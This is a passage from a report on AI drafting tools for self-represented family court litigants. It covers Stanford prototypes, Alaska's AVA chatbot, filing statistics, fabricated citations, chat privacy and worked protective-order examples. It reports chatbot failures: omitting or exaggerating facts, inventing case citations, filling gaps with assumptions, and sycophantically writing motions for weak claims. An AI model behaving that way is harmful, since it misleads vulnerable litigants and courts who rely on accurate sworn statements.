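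Lauritsen and Westermann would like to see the approach used on forms such as Washington State's request for a domestic violence order. Partway through the existing online interview, the user reaches a large empty box where she has to write her account largely unaided. They imagine a button beside the box that would open a conversation to help her write the statement, drawing on her earlier answers. In a variation, an advocate would get an automatic assessment of the draft and go over it with her. Apart from a quick prototype, both were still ideas when they wrote.

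### When a long interview loses the main request

A conversation feels more natural than a form, but it is a less reliable way to store facts. A Stanford team built a chatbot that interviewed tenants with disabilities and wrote letters asking their landlords for changes. Hagan and Al Haider report that a long interview could exceed the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. If a tenant first asked to keep an emotional support animal and then raised other problems, the model could lose the original request and write a letter asking for something else.

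The letter still read as fluent and professional, so nobody would suspect a problem from reading it alone. But a landlord has no duty to act on a request the letter leaves out. A parent could lose just as much if they began by describing the other parent's threat to take the child abroad, then spent forty minutes on missed school pickups, and the draft left out the threat.

The team solved this by having the system extract the key facts during the conversation, store them separately and write the letter from that record instead of the transcript. This is the reason for step two. Many current models can take in far more text than one interview produces, but they can still miss a detail, and a person or a program can check the draft against a stored list.

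Safeguards can cause omissions as well. The same chatbot had a rule that ended the conversation once a message met certain conditions, including one on length. Sometimes the rule ended the interview halfway through, and the letter came out wrong. By contrast, one legal aid partner praised a chatbot for refusing to move on until the user had given a full answer, which the students had considered a flaw.

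The most worrying result from Stanford concerns step six. The team working on eviction declarations had designed its tool for tenants to use alone. In testing, stressed users tended to trust polished text too much, and even educated volunteers playing tenants in a quiet classroom seemed ready to accept it unchecked. The team concluded that a frightened person without legal training can't be the safety check, and redesigned the tool for trained staff. These were small tests of prototypes, and role-play is weak evidence of how real tenants behave. Still, CLEO's safeguard depends on users reading the highlighted changes carefully, and these results give reason to doubt that many will. Hagan and Al Haider say that none of the five prototypes was ready for wide release as of summer 2026, and they set out a test of when such a tool is ready for a pilot.

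### One emergency statement, step by step

In an invented example, a court order says that six-year-old Leo lives with his mother. His father had him for the weekend and didn't bring him back. On Tuesday evening, his mother opens a tool on her phone to ask for an emergency order.

The interview asks whether a court order already exists. Because she answers yes, it goes on to the order's date, the case number and the return time. Rules put these into the form, along with the names and Leo's date of birth. The program stores the facts for her statement separately, and the model drafts this from them:

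> Under the order of March 3, 2026, my son Leo, who is six, lives with me, and his father must return him by 6 p.m. on Sundays. On Sunday, November 8, his father did not return him and texted me that Leo was staying with him. This is part of a pattern of disregarding the order. Leo has asthma, and he missed school on Monday and Tuesday. I am deeply worried about his wellbeing.

It reads well, and most parents would be glad to sign it. The table compares it with what she typed.

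| What the mother typed | What the draft did with it |
|---|---|
| The order of March 3 and the Sunday return time | Kept |
| Leo didn't come home on November 8 | Kept |
| The father's text that evening | Kept |
| The father was 40 minutes late once, in September | Turned into "a pattern of disregarding the order" |
| Leo has asthma | Kept |
| Leo's inhaler is at her home, and his father doesn't have one | Left out |
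| Leo missed school on Monday and Tuesday | Kept |

The draft leaves out the missing inhaler, which may be the strongest reason for a judge to act that week. It also exaggerates the father's lateness by calling it a "pattern." If she swears to that, he can answer that he was late once, and the judge may start to doubt the rest of her statement.

To catch both errors, the program has to compare the draft with the stored facts in two directions. Looking for a source for every sentence exposes the claimed pattern, which one late return doesn't support. Looking for every stored fact in the draft exposes the missing inhaler. The Stanford rule that each sentence must trace back to a fact covers only the first direction, so a statement with just one true sentence would pass.

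A simple rule can find a missing date or name. Deciding whether one late return amounts to a pattern takes judgment, so the program would need a second language model or a person, and a model may pass claims it should flag. In this case the comparison finds both problems. The program shows them to the mother, who deletes the claim of a pattern and restores the mention of the inhaler. It also flags the last sentence, which matches nothing she typed. She keeps it because she is worried, but removes "deeply".

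The checker then goes through its list of what makes a motion urgent and finds nothing about how serious the asthma is or whether she has tried to solve the problem herself. It asks what happens when Leo doesn't have his inhaler, and whether she has told his father about it. She answers that Leo went to the hospital with an attack in May, and that she texted his father about the inhaler on Monday morning and got no reply. The program stores both facts, and the middle of the statement now reads:

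> Leo has asthma. His inhaler is at my home, and his father does not have one. In May 2026 Leo went to the hospital with an asthma attack. On Monday, November 9, I texted his father about the inhaler, and he did not reply. Leo missed school on Monday and Tuesday.

The new version is plainer and much stronger. She prints it, signs it and takes it to the court, or files it electronically if the court allows.

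Some errors would pass through every step. If she had agreed on the phone that Leo could stay until Wednesday, and no question prompted her to mention it, the statement would be complete and fluent but misleading. If she typed the wrong date for the hospital visit, the program would copy it. A lawyer would probably have asked to see the messages and the hospital record.

### Assistants that courts run themselves

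Courts have been more cautious than the student teams and have started with tools further removed from drafting sworn statements. The closest example with a detailed public account is from Alaska, although it concerns probate, the process of passing on a dead person's property. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026), the state courts' administrative director, Stacey Marz, wanted a low-cost version of the family law helpline, where court staff explain matters such as divorce and protective orders. The result is the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), a chatbot that answers questions about probate.

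The court planned to build the chatbot in three months, but the work took well over a year and three months. The designers had restricted it to a set of approved material, but it went outside that material with every model they tried. When testers asked where to get legal help, it recommended the alumni network of Alaska's law school, although Alaska has no law school. Testers also disliked its condolences because grieving people were already getting them from everyone else in their lives, so the team removed them.

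To measure accuracy, the team wrote 91 probate questions, recorded AVA's answers and judged them by hand. According to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, the developer used these reviews to bring the answers closer to the approved content. Running all 91 questions took too much staff time, so the team cut the list to 16 according to NBC News, or 15 according to the podcast. The short list includes questions AVA had got wrong, complicated questions and common ones. The court can repeat this shorter test whenever the underlying model changes, which will happen often, but most of the original questions go unchecked.

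AVA opened to the public in January 2026, and its chat page was on the court's website in May. According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, AVA explains probate procedure, points to forms and links each answer to the court pages it came from. The court tells users to check those pages. AVA can't review or file documents, or discuss any other kind of case. The court keeps transcripts and may let outside organizations audit them.

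Marz told NBC News that the court had lowered its goals because it wasn't confident that a chatbot could do what its human facilitators do. AVA took that long even though it didn't draft anyone's story. Marz's requirement of complete accuracy and the models of the time explain part of the delay. A court would have at least as much reason to be strict about a tool that writes sworn statements in custody cases.

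The Litigant Portal goes further than AVA by helping people prepare documents. Free Law Project, a nonprofit known for its free archive of American court records, is building it for courts to run under their own names. Free Law Project's *How the Litigant Portal Works* divides the process into three phases. In the Assess phase, users identify their problem and their options by choosing from a menu or describing the problem to an AI chat, where they can also upload papers. In the Prepare phase, they complete the forms through a guided interview, by hand or with an AI tool called Navigator, which carries over what they have already said. In the Act phase, they get deadlines, courthouse hours, filing methods and referrals to legal aid. Electronic filing works only where the court connects its system.

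The portal also works without AI, and its menu and chat use the same court-supplied material. Free Law Project's *Request for Proposals* (2026) promises human review of the legal content before publication and logs of what the AI writes. The logs would let a court trace an error back to the draft where it began. CLEO's testers could do this in their experiments, but a person using a general chatbot generally can't do it for the court.

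Free Law Project planned to run a pilot from September to December 2026 and analyze the results at the end. The partner courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota are starting with evictions, traffic tickets and adult name changes, none of which requires a parent to swear to what happened to a child. Frank (2026), who leads the work with courts, reports in *A Summer of Site Visits* that the partners were still revising the content in August. At the Columbus court's self-help center, Frank went through a paper draft of the eviction questions with the managing attorney. In Phoenix, more than ten experts spent most of a workday on traffic tickets. They replaced "guilty" with "responsible", the word Arizona courts use in such cases, and added a route for people who have lost the ticket.

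## What happens when people take a general chatbot's drafts to court?

Almost none of the AI tools built for court forms are open to parents with a family case yet, but anyone can use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI) gives child custody as an example of an area where people are most likely to turn to a general chatbot. A chatbot can draft a petition in under a minute, and it will also write the sworn statement and the reply to the other side's lawyer. But it lacks most of the structure that makes a form tool's mistakes easy to find.

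### What a general chatbot lacks

A form tool serves one court or state and uses forms its designers have already chosen, while a general chatbot has no fixed form or jurisdiction. If a mother asks for "a motion to get my son back from his father", she may get a polished document with headings and a signature line when her court accepts only its own printed form. Unless she names her state, the chatbot has to guess which state's law applies. Current chatbots often ask for the state or search the web for the right form, but no rule requires them to do so every time.

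A general chatbot has no set questions that it must ask, such as whether a court order already exists. A user who doesn't mention her order may get a petition for a new one when she only needed to enforce the old one. She has to know which facts to mention, and that is what a person without a lawyer is least likely to know.

A chatbot's high score on legal exams is a poor guide to how well it will help a parent without a lawyer. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that the standard tests of legal AI use questions in which experts have already put the facts in a sensible order and removed the irrelevant ones. Lawyers do this for their clients, but self-represented litigants type in the facts unsorted. In a Federal Judicial Center survey that Lou and Shin cite, judges and court clerks reported that self-represented litigants' papers often left out important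 information or buried it in a narrative that was hard to follow.

Lou and Shin tested how three small OpenAI models handle messy questions by altering 100 multiple-choice law exam questions. One version had a typo every two, three or four words. Another had 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it. A third had two such sentences between each sentence of the question and between the answer choices. The models generally became less accurate, and their ranking changed, so the best model for a lawyer's clean question may not be the best for a self-represented litigant's messier one.

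The three models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) are far weaker than today's chatbots, which probably cope much better with typos. A hundred questions are also too few to measure a small drop. However, scenery is easy to ignore, while a real account of a separation is full of details that seem relevant but aren't. Lou and Shin expect those details to do more damage.

Missing facts may be a bigger problem than messy ones. Yang and colleagues (2025), as described by Lou and Shin, found that models filled in details the user had left out with their own assumptions and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) found that training models to reason better made them worse at declining to answer when they should, by 24% on average. Newer models have appeared since, but the second result suggests that a stronger model isn't necessarily more cautious. A father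 who forgets to mention that another state's court made the custody order could get a confidently worded motion addressed to the wrong court.

General chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. If a father writes that his ex-wife is in contempt because she was late for two handovers, a lawyer would ask how late she was and what the order says about it. A chatbot may simply write the motion. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) suggests that such agreement may lead people to file weak cases by making shaky claims feel justified. This is only a suggested cause, since Cohen-Sasson studied court records, not conversations with chatbots. Asking the chatbot to argue the other parent's side partly helps, but someone who is sure they are right has little reason to ask.

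### How common AI drafts have become

The best counts of AI drafting come from outside family court. Two large studies cover US federal courts, which leave divorce and custody to the states, and a third study covers lawsuits in state courts.

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) used records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases with a self-represented party stayed around 11% for almost two decades, then rose to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs, who, unlike defendants, choose to go to court.

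The rise was steep in the kinds of case where many people already went without a lawyer, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and almost absent where few did, such as patents. Shah and Levy note that filing in the first group consists largely of writing a clear account of what happened. The same is true of most family court filings.

Cohen-Sasson found a similar rise in 2.8 million federal filings. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.3% of cases before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 16.9% afterwards. Their share reached 22.3% in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year.

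These figures don't prove that chatbots caused the rise, and Shah and Levy don't claim they do. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Household debt was climbing, and people who can't pay their debts can't afford lawyers. In 2025, federal agencies also dropped many of the cases they used to bring on behalf of ordinary people, who then had to sue for themselves. According to the response, self-represented litigants' share of the federal docket also rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, long before ChatGPT.

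The last point is doubtful. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the non-prisoner share in the 89 main federal districts stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% every year from 2005 to 2022, which includes the financial crisis. The retreat of federal agencies can't explain the growth in 2023 and 2024 either, though it may well have added to the jump in 2025. AI is probably a large part of the cause, but nobody has measured how large.

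The text of the filings gives more direct evidence. Three teams have looked for signs of AI in complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit.

| Complaints | Method | Share with signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 from federal courts, 200 for each year from 2019 to 2026, with and without lawyers | Pangram, a commercial AI detector | 1% in 2023, 18% in early 2026 |
| 12,842 from federal courts, 2018 to 2025, all by self-represented plaintiffs | Three features of style, compared with complaints from before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT, 13.9% of freely written complaints and 4.3% of those on court forms |
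| Complaints from Santa Clara County, California, one of four state courts studied | Detectors tuned on filings known to contain AI text | Near zero in 2022, more than a third in 2026 |

The first row comes from Shah and Levy. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, so it rarely mistakes a human's legal writing for AI. But the 2026 sample has only 200 complaints, so the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%. The sample also comes from an archive that volunteers fill, many of them lawyers and journalists, so it underrepresents complaints by people without lawyers. If those people use AI more than lawyers do, the 18% estimate is too low.

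The second row comes from Cohen-Sasson, whose method scores each complaint on how even its sentence lengths are, how varied its vocabulary is, and how many words it contains that AI overuses. Some people write like that without AI, so Cohen-Sasson took the share of complaints from before ChatGPT that scored above the threshold and subtracted it from the share after it. The gap between freely written complaints and those on court forms matters here because most family court papers are forms. Either people use AI less when they have a form to fill in, or its traces are harder to see in a few short boxes.

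The third row comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. In that study, one AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints from 2026, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore looked for filings in which AI use was certain, and found them among cases where judges had criticized someone for citing cases that don't exist. They combined these with ordinary filings into a test set, then estimated how many new complaints look more like the AI filings than like filings from before ChatGPT. They call the estimates conservative. The method could miss people who check their drafts carefully, since they may well write differently from people whose citations are fabricated.

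More than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in San Francisco, excluding debt collection cases, show signs of AI, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Among self-represented litigants in Santa Clara, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026). The Santa Clara figures come from a brief news item and deserve some caution, but they are the closest available to the people this report is about. They probably don't include family cases, which in California normally begin with a petition or request on a printed form, not with a complaint.

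AI detectors can also be unfair to individuals. Georgetown Law cites research in which they disproportionately flagged work by non-native English speakers. It also cites a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. A family judge should not use such a tool to decide whether a mother wrote her own statement.

### How the cases end

More people reach court without lawyers, but few win. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says it's still "very, very, very rare" for a self-represented litigant to win a federal case. Shah and Levy compared cases from before and after chatbots arrived, looking at those that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed 60% of them before and 63% after. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, clear losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%.

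Georgetown Law sees the fall in losses and the rise in settlements as a sign that people without lawyers may be doing better. But half of the fall in losses was offset by a rise in dismissals, which also leave the plaintiff with nothing. The three-percentage-point rise in settlements is more encouraging, although the records don't show what the plaintiffs got.

Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that show signs of AI with those that don't, using only freely written complaints from after ChatGPT's release. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the AI-flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (47.8% versus 39.0%). Plaintiffs won three of the 47 flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 28 of the 333 others, too few wins to show whether the groups differ. Many recent cases are still open, so these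 percentages may change.

The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.0 in complaints from before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson offers two main explanations for why they did worse. Chatbots may be better at citing law than at setting out the specific facts that make a claim believable, or easier drafting may bring in weaker cases that nobody would have filed before. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

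Which explanation is right matters for family court. If the weakness is in the cases, a mother with a strong case has little to fear from using a chatbot, but if it is in the writing, she has a lot to fear, because a custody statement consists almost entirely of specific facts. The dismissal rates probably don't carry over to family court, because federal judges dismiss many complaints for failing to state a plausible legal claim, while a family judge who has a child's safety to consider will often ask about a vague petition at a hearing.

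AI drafting also seems to reach newcomers. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4% of flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in it before, compared with 70.2% of other complaints. AI drafting doesn't seem to reach the poorest people in particular. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release, and plaintiffs who filed flagged complaints were not significantly more likely to have one.

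Judge Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, and many of her colleagues find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). She notices errors in some filings but can often follow the argument better than when the litigant wrote alone, according to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*. These accounts are anecdotal, and they don't conflict with the dismissal figures, since a clear complaint can make it easier for a judge to see that the case is weak. Clarity may help more in family court, where the usual problem with a parent's statement is that the judge can't find the important facts in it.

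### Fabricated citations

A language model writes by predicting likely text, and legal citations follow a predictable pattern of names, volume numbers and years. So it can produce a convincing reference to a case that never existed, or attach an invented quotation to a real one. Chatbots that search the web do this less often, but a person can't tell from the citation alone whether the chatbot looked it up.

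Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court cases in which judges found that someone had relied on such errors. He had counted more than 1,200 by April 2026, about 800 of them from US courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). He recently had ten cases from ten courts in one day and said the rate was still rising, so the total must be much higher by now. The count excludes fabricated citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored without comment.

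Lawyers make these mistakes too. In March 2026, a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 over AI-generated errors. But a lawyer can look up a case in a commercial database in a minute or two. Self-represented litigants usually have no access to those databases and often don't know that AI can invent a case, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which draws on several court rulings. There also appears to be no research on whether these litigants can judge the quality of AI-written legal text, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026).

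Made-up citations have also appeared in family courts. In the 2025 Australian case Helmold & Mariya (No 2), a person appealing a family court decision without a lawyer relied on AI-assisted documents that cited nonexistent cases. This also makes work for judges and the other side, who have to search for the cases before concluding that they don't exist.

In a Georgia divorce, the husband's lawyer wrote a proposed order for the judge to sign, as lawyers in busy courts often do, and it cited fictitious cases. Nobody looked up the cases, and the judge signed the order. The Georgia Court of Appeals threw it out in 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500. In Ars Technica's *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, retired judge Browning says more such cases are "frighteningly likely", in family law and elsewhere. A lawyer submitted these citations, but a judge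 could also miss fake ones from a self-represented litigant. When neither side has a lawyer, the judge may be the only person able to check the citations.

The simplest protection in most family filings is to leave citations out. These filings depend on facts, so a parent can usually delete every case from a chatbot's draft without weakening it. That doesn't work for an appeal, where the argument is about law and a litigant has to cite legal authority.

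### Can courts cope with more filings?

The law professor Yonathan Arbel argues that cheap AI help could bring courts more claims than they can handle. Most people with a legal claim never pursue it because doing so takes too much money and effort, and courts tacitly depend on this. If drafting takes almost no money or effort, many more people will file. The number of judges won't rise to match, so cases will take longer or get less attention.

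Shah and Levy compare the situation to that of the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which temporarily closed to submissions in 2023 when AI-written stories pushed them to five times the usual number. Unlike a magazine, which can hire more editors, federal courts need Congress to add judges. Current guidance also bars federal judges from drafting opinions with AI.

By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries, such as motions, responses and orders, per court in their first 180 days than before chatbots. Each entry takes up some of the court's time. Part of the increase comes from more cases, and the rest from more activity in each case, which rose from 16.9 entries to 23.3. Cases with lawyers also got busier, from 18.2 entries to 22.5, so people without lawyers aren't the only source of the added activity.

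So far the courts have kept up with these drafts. In Shah and Levy's data, self-represented cases took no longer to finish. But the time a case takes is a poor measure of judges' workload, since a judge can keep up for a while by spending less time on each case.

Georgetown Law objects to the word "burden". It argues that people without lawyers are using the one resource they can afford, and warns that companies filing debt collection lawsuits in bulk with AI will burden the courts unless someone restrains them. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard is valuable in itself, even for someone who loses, and that if the success rate stays the same, more filings mean more people get a remedy. These are good reasons not to discourage people from filing, but the courts would still have to handle the extra filings with the same number of judges.

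Family courts have less room than federal courts for a surge in people without lawyers, because most of their litigants already have none. But a custody case can stay open until the child grows up, and either parent can file again at any time. If a motion used to take a weekend to write and now takes ten minutes, an angry father can file one after every late handover. The mother has to answer each one, and pay for it if she has a lawyer. Shah and Levy worry about this imbalance for government agencies, which can't increase their responses as quickly as people can sue, but a parent on a low wage is much less able to keep up than an agency.

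### What happens to private facts

To get a useful draft, a person has to tell the chatbot what happened, which in a family case may include a child's diagnosis, details of violence, or an address the other parent doesn't know. If they told a lawyer the same things, attorney-client privilege would normally keep the conversation from the other side. A chatbot is not a lawyer, and the company behind it usually stores the chats. The company may also train later models on them, depending on the service and the user's settings, and a court can order it to hand them over. Official guidance for judges in England and Wales tells them to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as if they had published it to the world.

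A litigant can reduce the risk by typing "my son" and "the father" instead of names, and by adding addresses, birth dates and case numbers to the finished draft by hand, which also keeps the chatbot from getting them wrong. These steps don't make a detailed story anonymous, and they won't help if the other side obtains the whole chat.

It is unsettled whether the other side can demand a person's chatbot material. American courts generally protect "work product", the material that a party or a lawyer prepares for a lawsuit. In February 2026, the judge in United States v. Heppner, a criminal case in New York, refused to protect documents that a defendant had made with Claude. The defendant had lawyers but had used Claude on his own initiative, and Claude's privacy policy gave him no good reason to expect secrecy. The same month, in Warner v. Gilbarco, a federal judge in Michigan ruled that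 a woman suing her former employer without a lawyer did not have to hand over her ChatGPT material.

In Morgan v. V2X, another employment case from 2026, Judge Braswell accepted that a self-represented plaintiff's work with AI could count as work product, but ordered him to say which tool he had used. She also barred the parties from putting the other side's confidential documents into an AI tool unless its provider had agreed not to train on them or pass them on. Ordinary consumer chatbots would have trouble meeting that condition. A parent who receives the other parent's bank statements or a child's therapy records under a similar order could break it by pasting them into a chatbot for a summary.

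The difference between Heppner and the other two cases makes some sense, because a person without a lawyer does the lawyer's work herself, and her preparation deserves the same protection. But these are federal rulings, and a state family court does not have to follow them. Work-product protection also covers only material that someone prepares for a case. It probably wouldn't cover chats from the months before that preparation, such as a father asking how to make his income look smaller or a mother writing that she might have overreacted. The other side could ask for those chats and compare them with the parent's sworn statement.

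## Can AI safely help write a request for a protective order?

A judge often acts on a request for a protective order within a day, based only on the written request. AI can safely help write one only if every fact in the draft comes from the person asking for protection, with neutral questions to fill any gaps, and the abuser cannot see what that person types. A general chatbot does not guarantee either condition.

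### What the request has to show

In California, people request court protection from domestic violence with form DV-100, the Judicial Council of California's *Request for Domestic Violence Restraining Order* (2025). The form is 13 pages long, and at least three other forms go with it.

The petitioner must have one of the listed relationships with the other person, such as a marriage, a dating relationship, a child together, a close family tie or a shared home as more than roommates. Someone threatened by a neighbor or a cousin needs a different form, CH-100. An AI service on Ezel's *CH-100* page turns a typed story into that form only, so a woman threatened by her ex-boyfriend would be paying for the wrong form, according to the page. Madera County Superior Court's *Domestic Violence Restraining Order* (2026), an official packet for applicants, also names the wrong form. It refers them to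 CH-109 for their service deadline, although their notice of hearing is DV-109. A chatbot that relies on the packet may repeat the error.

The other person's conduct must also meet the legal definition of abuse. Public.Law's *Family Code section 6203* defines abuse as intentionally or recklessly causing or attempting to cause bodily injury, sexual assault, making someone reasonably fear imminent serious injury, or any behavior a judge could forbid under section 6320. That last category is very broad. According to Public.Law's *Family Code section 6320*, it includes stalking, harassment, and conduct that destroys a person's emotional calm, including through phones and online accounts. It also includes coercive control, which is a pattern of interfering with someone's freedom, such as by cutting them off from friends or monitoring their money.

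A chatbot will readily write that a husband "engaged in a pattern of coercive control", but a judge needs to know what he did, such as taking his wife's bank card in March. Unkind behavior isn't always enough for a protective order. In 2021, a California appeals court held that calling a former boyfriend a derogatory name and missing custody exchanges didn't qualify.

States differ on how recent the danger must be. In Nebraska, a judge who grants an order without a hearing must find that the petitioner reasonably appears to be in immediate danger. California requires reasonable proof of a past act of abuse and sets no fixed time limit, but dates still matter because the judge will want to know whether the abuse is continuing. To order someone out of a shared home before the hearing, a California judge also needs evidence of an assault or a threat of one.

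Finally, the petitioner chooses the orders she wants. A judge can immediately forbid contact, order the other person to stay a set distance from her home, work or car, protect pets, and give her control of property such as a phone. Custody requires another form, DV-105. Child support and the transfer of a phone number have to wait for the hearing.

In California, a protective order automatically bans the person it restrains from having guns, but the petitioner should still list any guns she knows of, because the judge can alert the police, who must then do what they can to collect them. Leaving out a gun can do more harm in states where the judge decides whether to impose a ban. In 2021, that was the case for temporary orders in 13 states, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *In 13 states, a judge decides...* (2021).

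### Which petitions judges grant

The most useful study of petition content is Groggel's *The Role of Place and Sociodemographic Characteristics...* (2021), which covers 1,044 petitions filed in Nebraska in 2015 against current or former partners. Judges denied 20% of them at the first decision. Groggel estimated how much each feature changed the chance of a temporary order, with the others held constant.

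| What the petition described | Change in the chance of an order |
|---|---|
| Physical abuse | +21 percentage points |
| An incident in the past three months | +16 |
| Severe injury, including choking | +10 |
| Sexual abuse | +9 |
| Threats | +9 |
| Stalking | +4, possibly by chance |
| More incidents | −1, possibly by chance |

A tool should therefore focus on what happened and when, and not push the petitioner to list as many incidents as possible. But the findings behind this advice are correlations, and Groggel counted an order to appear at a hearing as a success along with immediate protection. Better drafting also can't remove the gaps that had nothing to do with the abuse. Men were 13 percentage points less likely than women to get an order, and married petitioners were 15 points less likely than unmarried ones who lived with the abuser.

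*The Denial of Emergency Protection* (Jordan, Pritchard and colleagues, 2008) examined 2,205 petitions that Kentucky judges denied in the 2003 fiscal year, about 7% of those filed. In 51% of the denials, the judge thought the petition described too little violence or threat. In 21%, the parties' relationship didn't qualify. Only about 55 petitions failed because they gave no date or described events too long ago, and about 39 because they were incomplete, incorrect or illegible. Judges rarely cited clerical faults, so a tool that only fixes those would have prevented few of these denials.

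In one study of denied petitions, among those that described physical abuse, the ones judges called insufficient didn't describe significantly fewer acts than the others. Of ten kinds of physical abuse, only choking or attempted drowning made a significant difference: judges were less likely to call a petition insufficient if it described either. The study is old and included no granted petitions for comparison, but its findings are a good reason to check that a draft doesn't change "choking" to "grabbing".

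Writing quality may matter as well. *Violence Risk or Writing Quality?* (Hardesty, Park and colleagues, 2025) examined 90 petitions by mothers in a large Midwestern county. More severe violence was associated with getting an emergency order, but the association was no longer significant after accounting for writing quality. More readable petitions did better, while neatness and chronological order made no difference. With only 90 petitions, severity could have lost its significance because it overlaps with writing quality. *The Whole Story* (Fitzgerald and Douglas, 2020) found that narratives in Queensland, Australia, fell into three types, which varied with who made the application and with the outcome.

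If readability sways judges, AI could help a badly hurt woman who writes poorly, but it could also help someone with a weak or false claim. No published study appears to compare AI drafts with people's own in real protective order cases, so the size of either effect is unknown.

### A worked request

Elena is an invented petitioner in California. On Monday, November 23, 2026, she opens a form tool on her phone. Before anything else, it asks who else can get into her phone or accounts. She answers that Daniel, her former partner, pays for the phone plan and that they share an Apple account. The tool tells her to stop and use a device he has never had access to. She continues on a friend's laptop and types:

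> He keeps calling my work. Saturday he came to get the rest of his stuff and got mad and he had his hand on my neck and I couldn't really talk, then Mia came in and he stopped. He said stuff about if I take Mia. Last summer he shoved me into the door. He always knows where I am, he asked why I was at the clinic on Thursday and I never told him. He moved out in September but he still has a key. He used to hunt.

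The applicant's account contains most of what a judge needs, but it only implies the most serious facts. The tool prompts the applicant for those facts without suggesting answers.

| Question | Elena's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What is your relationship to Daniel? | We lived together from 2021 to September, never married. Mia is our daughter, she's 4 |
| 2. What date and time did he come over? | The 21st, around 6 pm |
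| 3. What did he do with his hand, and could you breathe and speak? | Squeezed my throat. Couldn't breathe or talk for maybe ten seconds. I was hoarse until Sunday night |
| 4. What did he say about Mia, as exactly as you remember? | "If you take Mia I'll put you in the ground" |
| 5. Did anyone else see or hear it? | Just Mia. My neighbor knocked after but I don't know what she heard |
| 6. Does he have a gun, or could he get one? | A hunting rifle. It was in his brother's garage in October |
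| 7. When did he shove you, and were you hurt? | July, not sure what day. Bruise on my arm, I have a photo |

Her third answer mentions strangulation, so besides adding it to the draft, the tool should pause, tell her to see a doctor that day and give her the number of a domestic violence hotline. Strangulation can cause injuries that appear days later, and it is one of the best-known warning signs that a partner may later kill. For its other questions, the tool could draw on existing work, such as the risk factor guides that the Center for Court Innovation created to help civil judges and self-represented litigants recognize warning signs.

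The language model then writes the statement. Each sentence has a source that Elena can check.

| Sentence in the statement | Source |
|---|---|
| On Saturday, November 21, 2026, at about 6 p.m., Daniel came to my apartment to get his belongings. | First account, answer 2 |
| He got angry, put his hand on my throat and squeezed. | First account, answer 3 |
| I could not breathe or speak for about ten seconds, and I was hoarse until Sunday night. | Answer 3 |
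| He stopped when our daughter Mia, who is four, came in. | First account, answer 1 |
| He told me, "If you take Mia I'll put you in the ground." | Answer 4 |
| My neighbor knocked afterwards. I do not know what she heard. | Answer 5 |
| In July 2026 he shoved me into a door, which left a bruise on my arm. I have a photo. | First account, answer 7 |
| He asked why I had been at an appointment on Thursday, November 19. I had not told him about it. | First account; Elena changed "clinic" to "appointment" |
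| He pays for my phone plan, and we share an Apple account. | Safety question |
| He keeps calling me at work, and he still has a key to my apartment. | First account |

The statement gives the facts that make it likely Daniel tracks her phone, but leaves the inference to the judge because she doesn't know whether he does. It also contains no legal labels.

Lauritsen and Westermann, who proposed a chat helper for this kind of narrative, expect some critics to call it "coaching the witness". The third question shows how close a tool can come to that. "Did he strangle you?" would give Elena the word "strangle", while she can truthfully answer the question about breathing either way. Lauritsen and Westermann also want the court and the other party to know that the litigant had AI help. A saved list of the questions would let them judge whether any was leading.

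Next, the tool lists the available orders beside the facts that might support them, and Elena chooses. She ticks no contact and a 100-yard stay-away order covering herself, her home, her workplace and Mia's daycare. She names Mia as a protected person, lists the rifle and its last known location, and attaches DV-105 to ask for custody. Under "other orders" she asks for her key back. The tool also shows a box for permission to record calls that violate the order, which she probably wouldn't have thought to request. She doesn't need a move-out order because Daniel has already left.

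### A draft that fails

A general chatbot that got only Elena's first paragraph and a request to make it sound professional might produce this:

> On November 21, Daniel became physically aggressive during an argument about our separation and grabbed my neck area in front of our daughter, who was traumatized. I was terrified that he would kill me. He has a long history of violence. I respectfully ask the Court to order him not to contact me.

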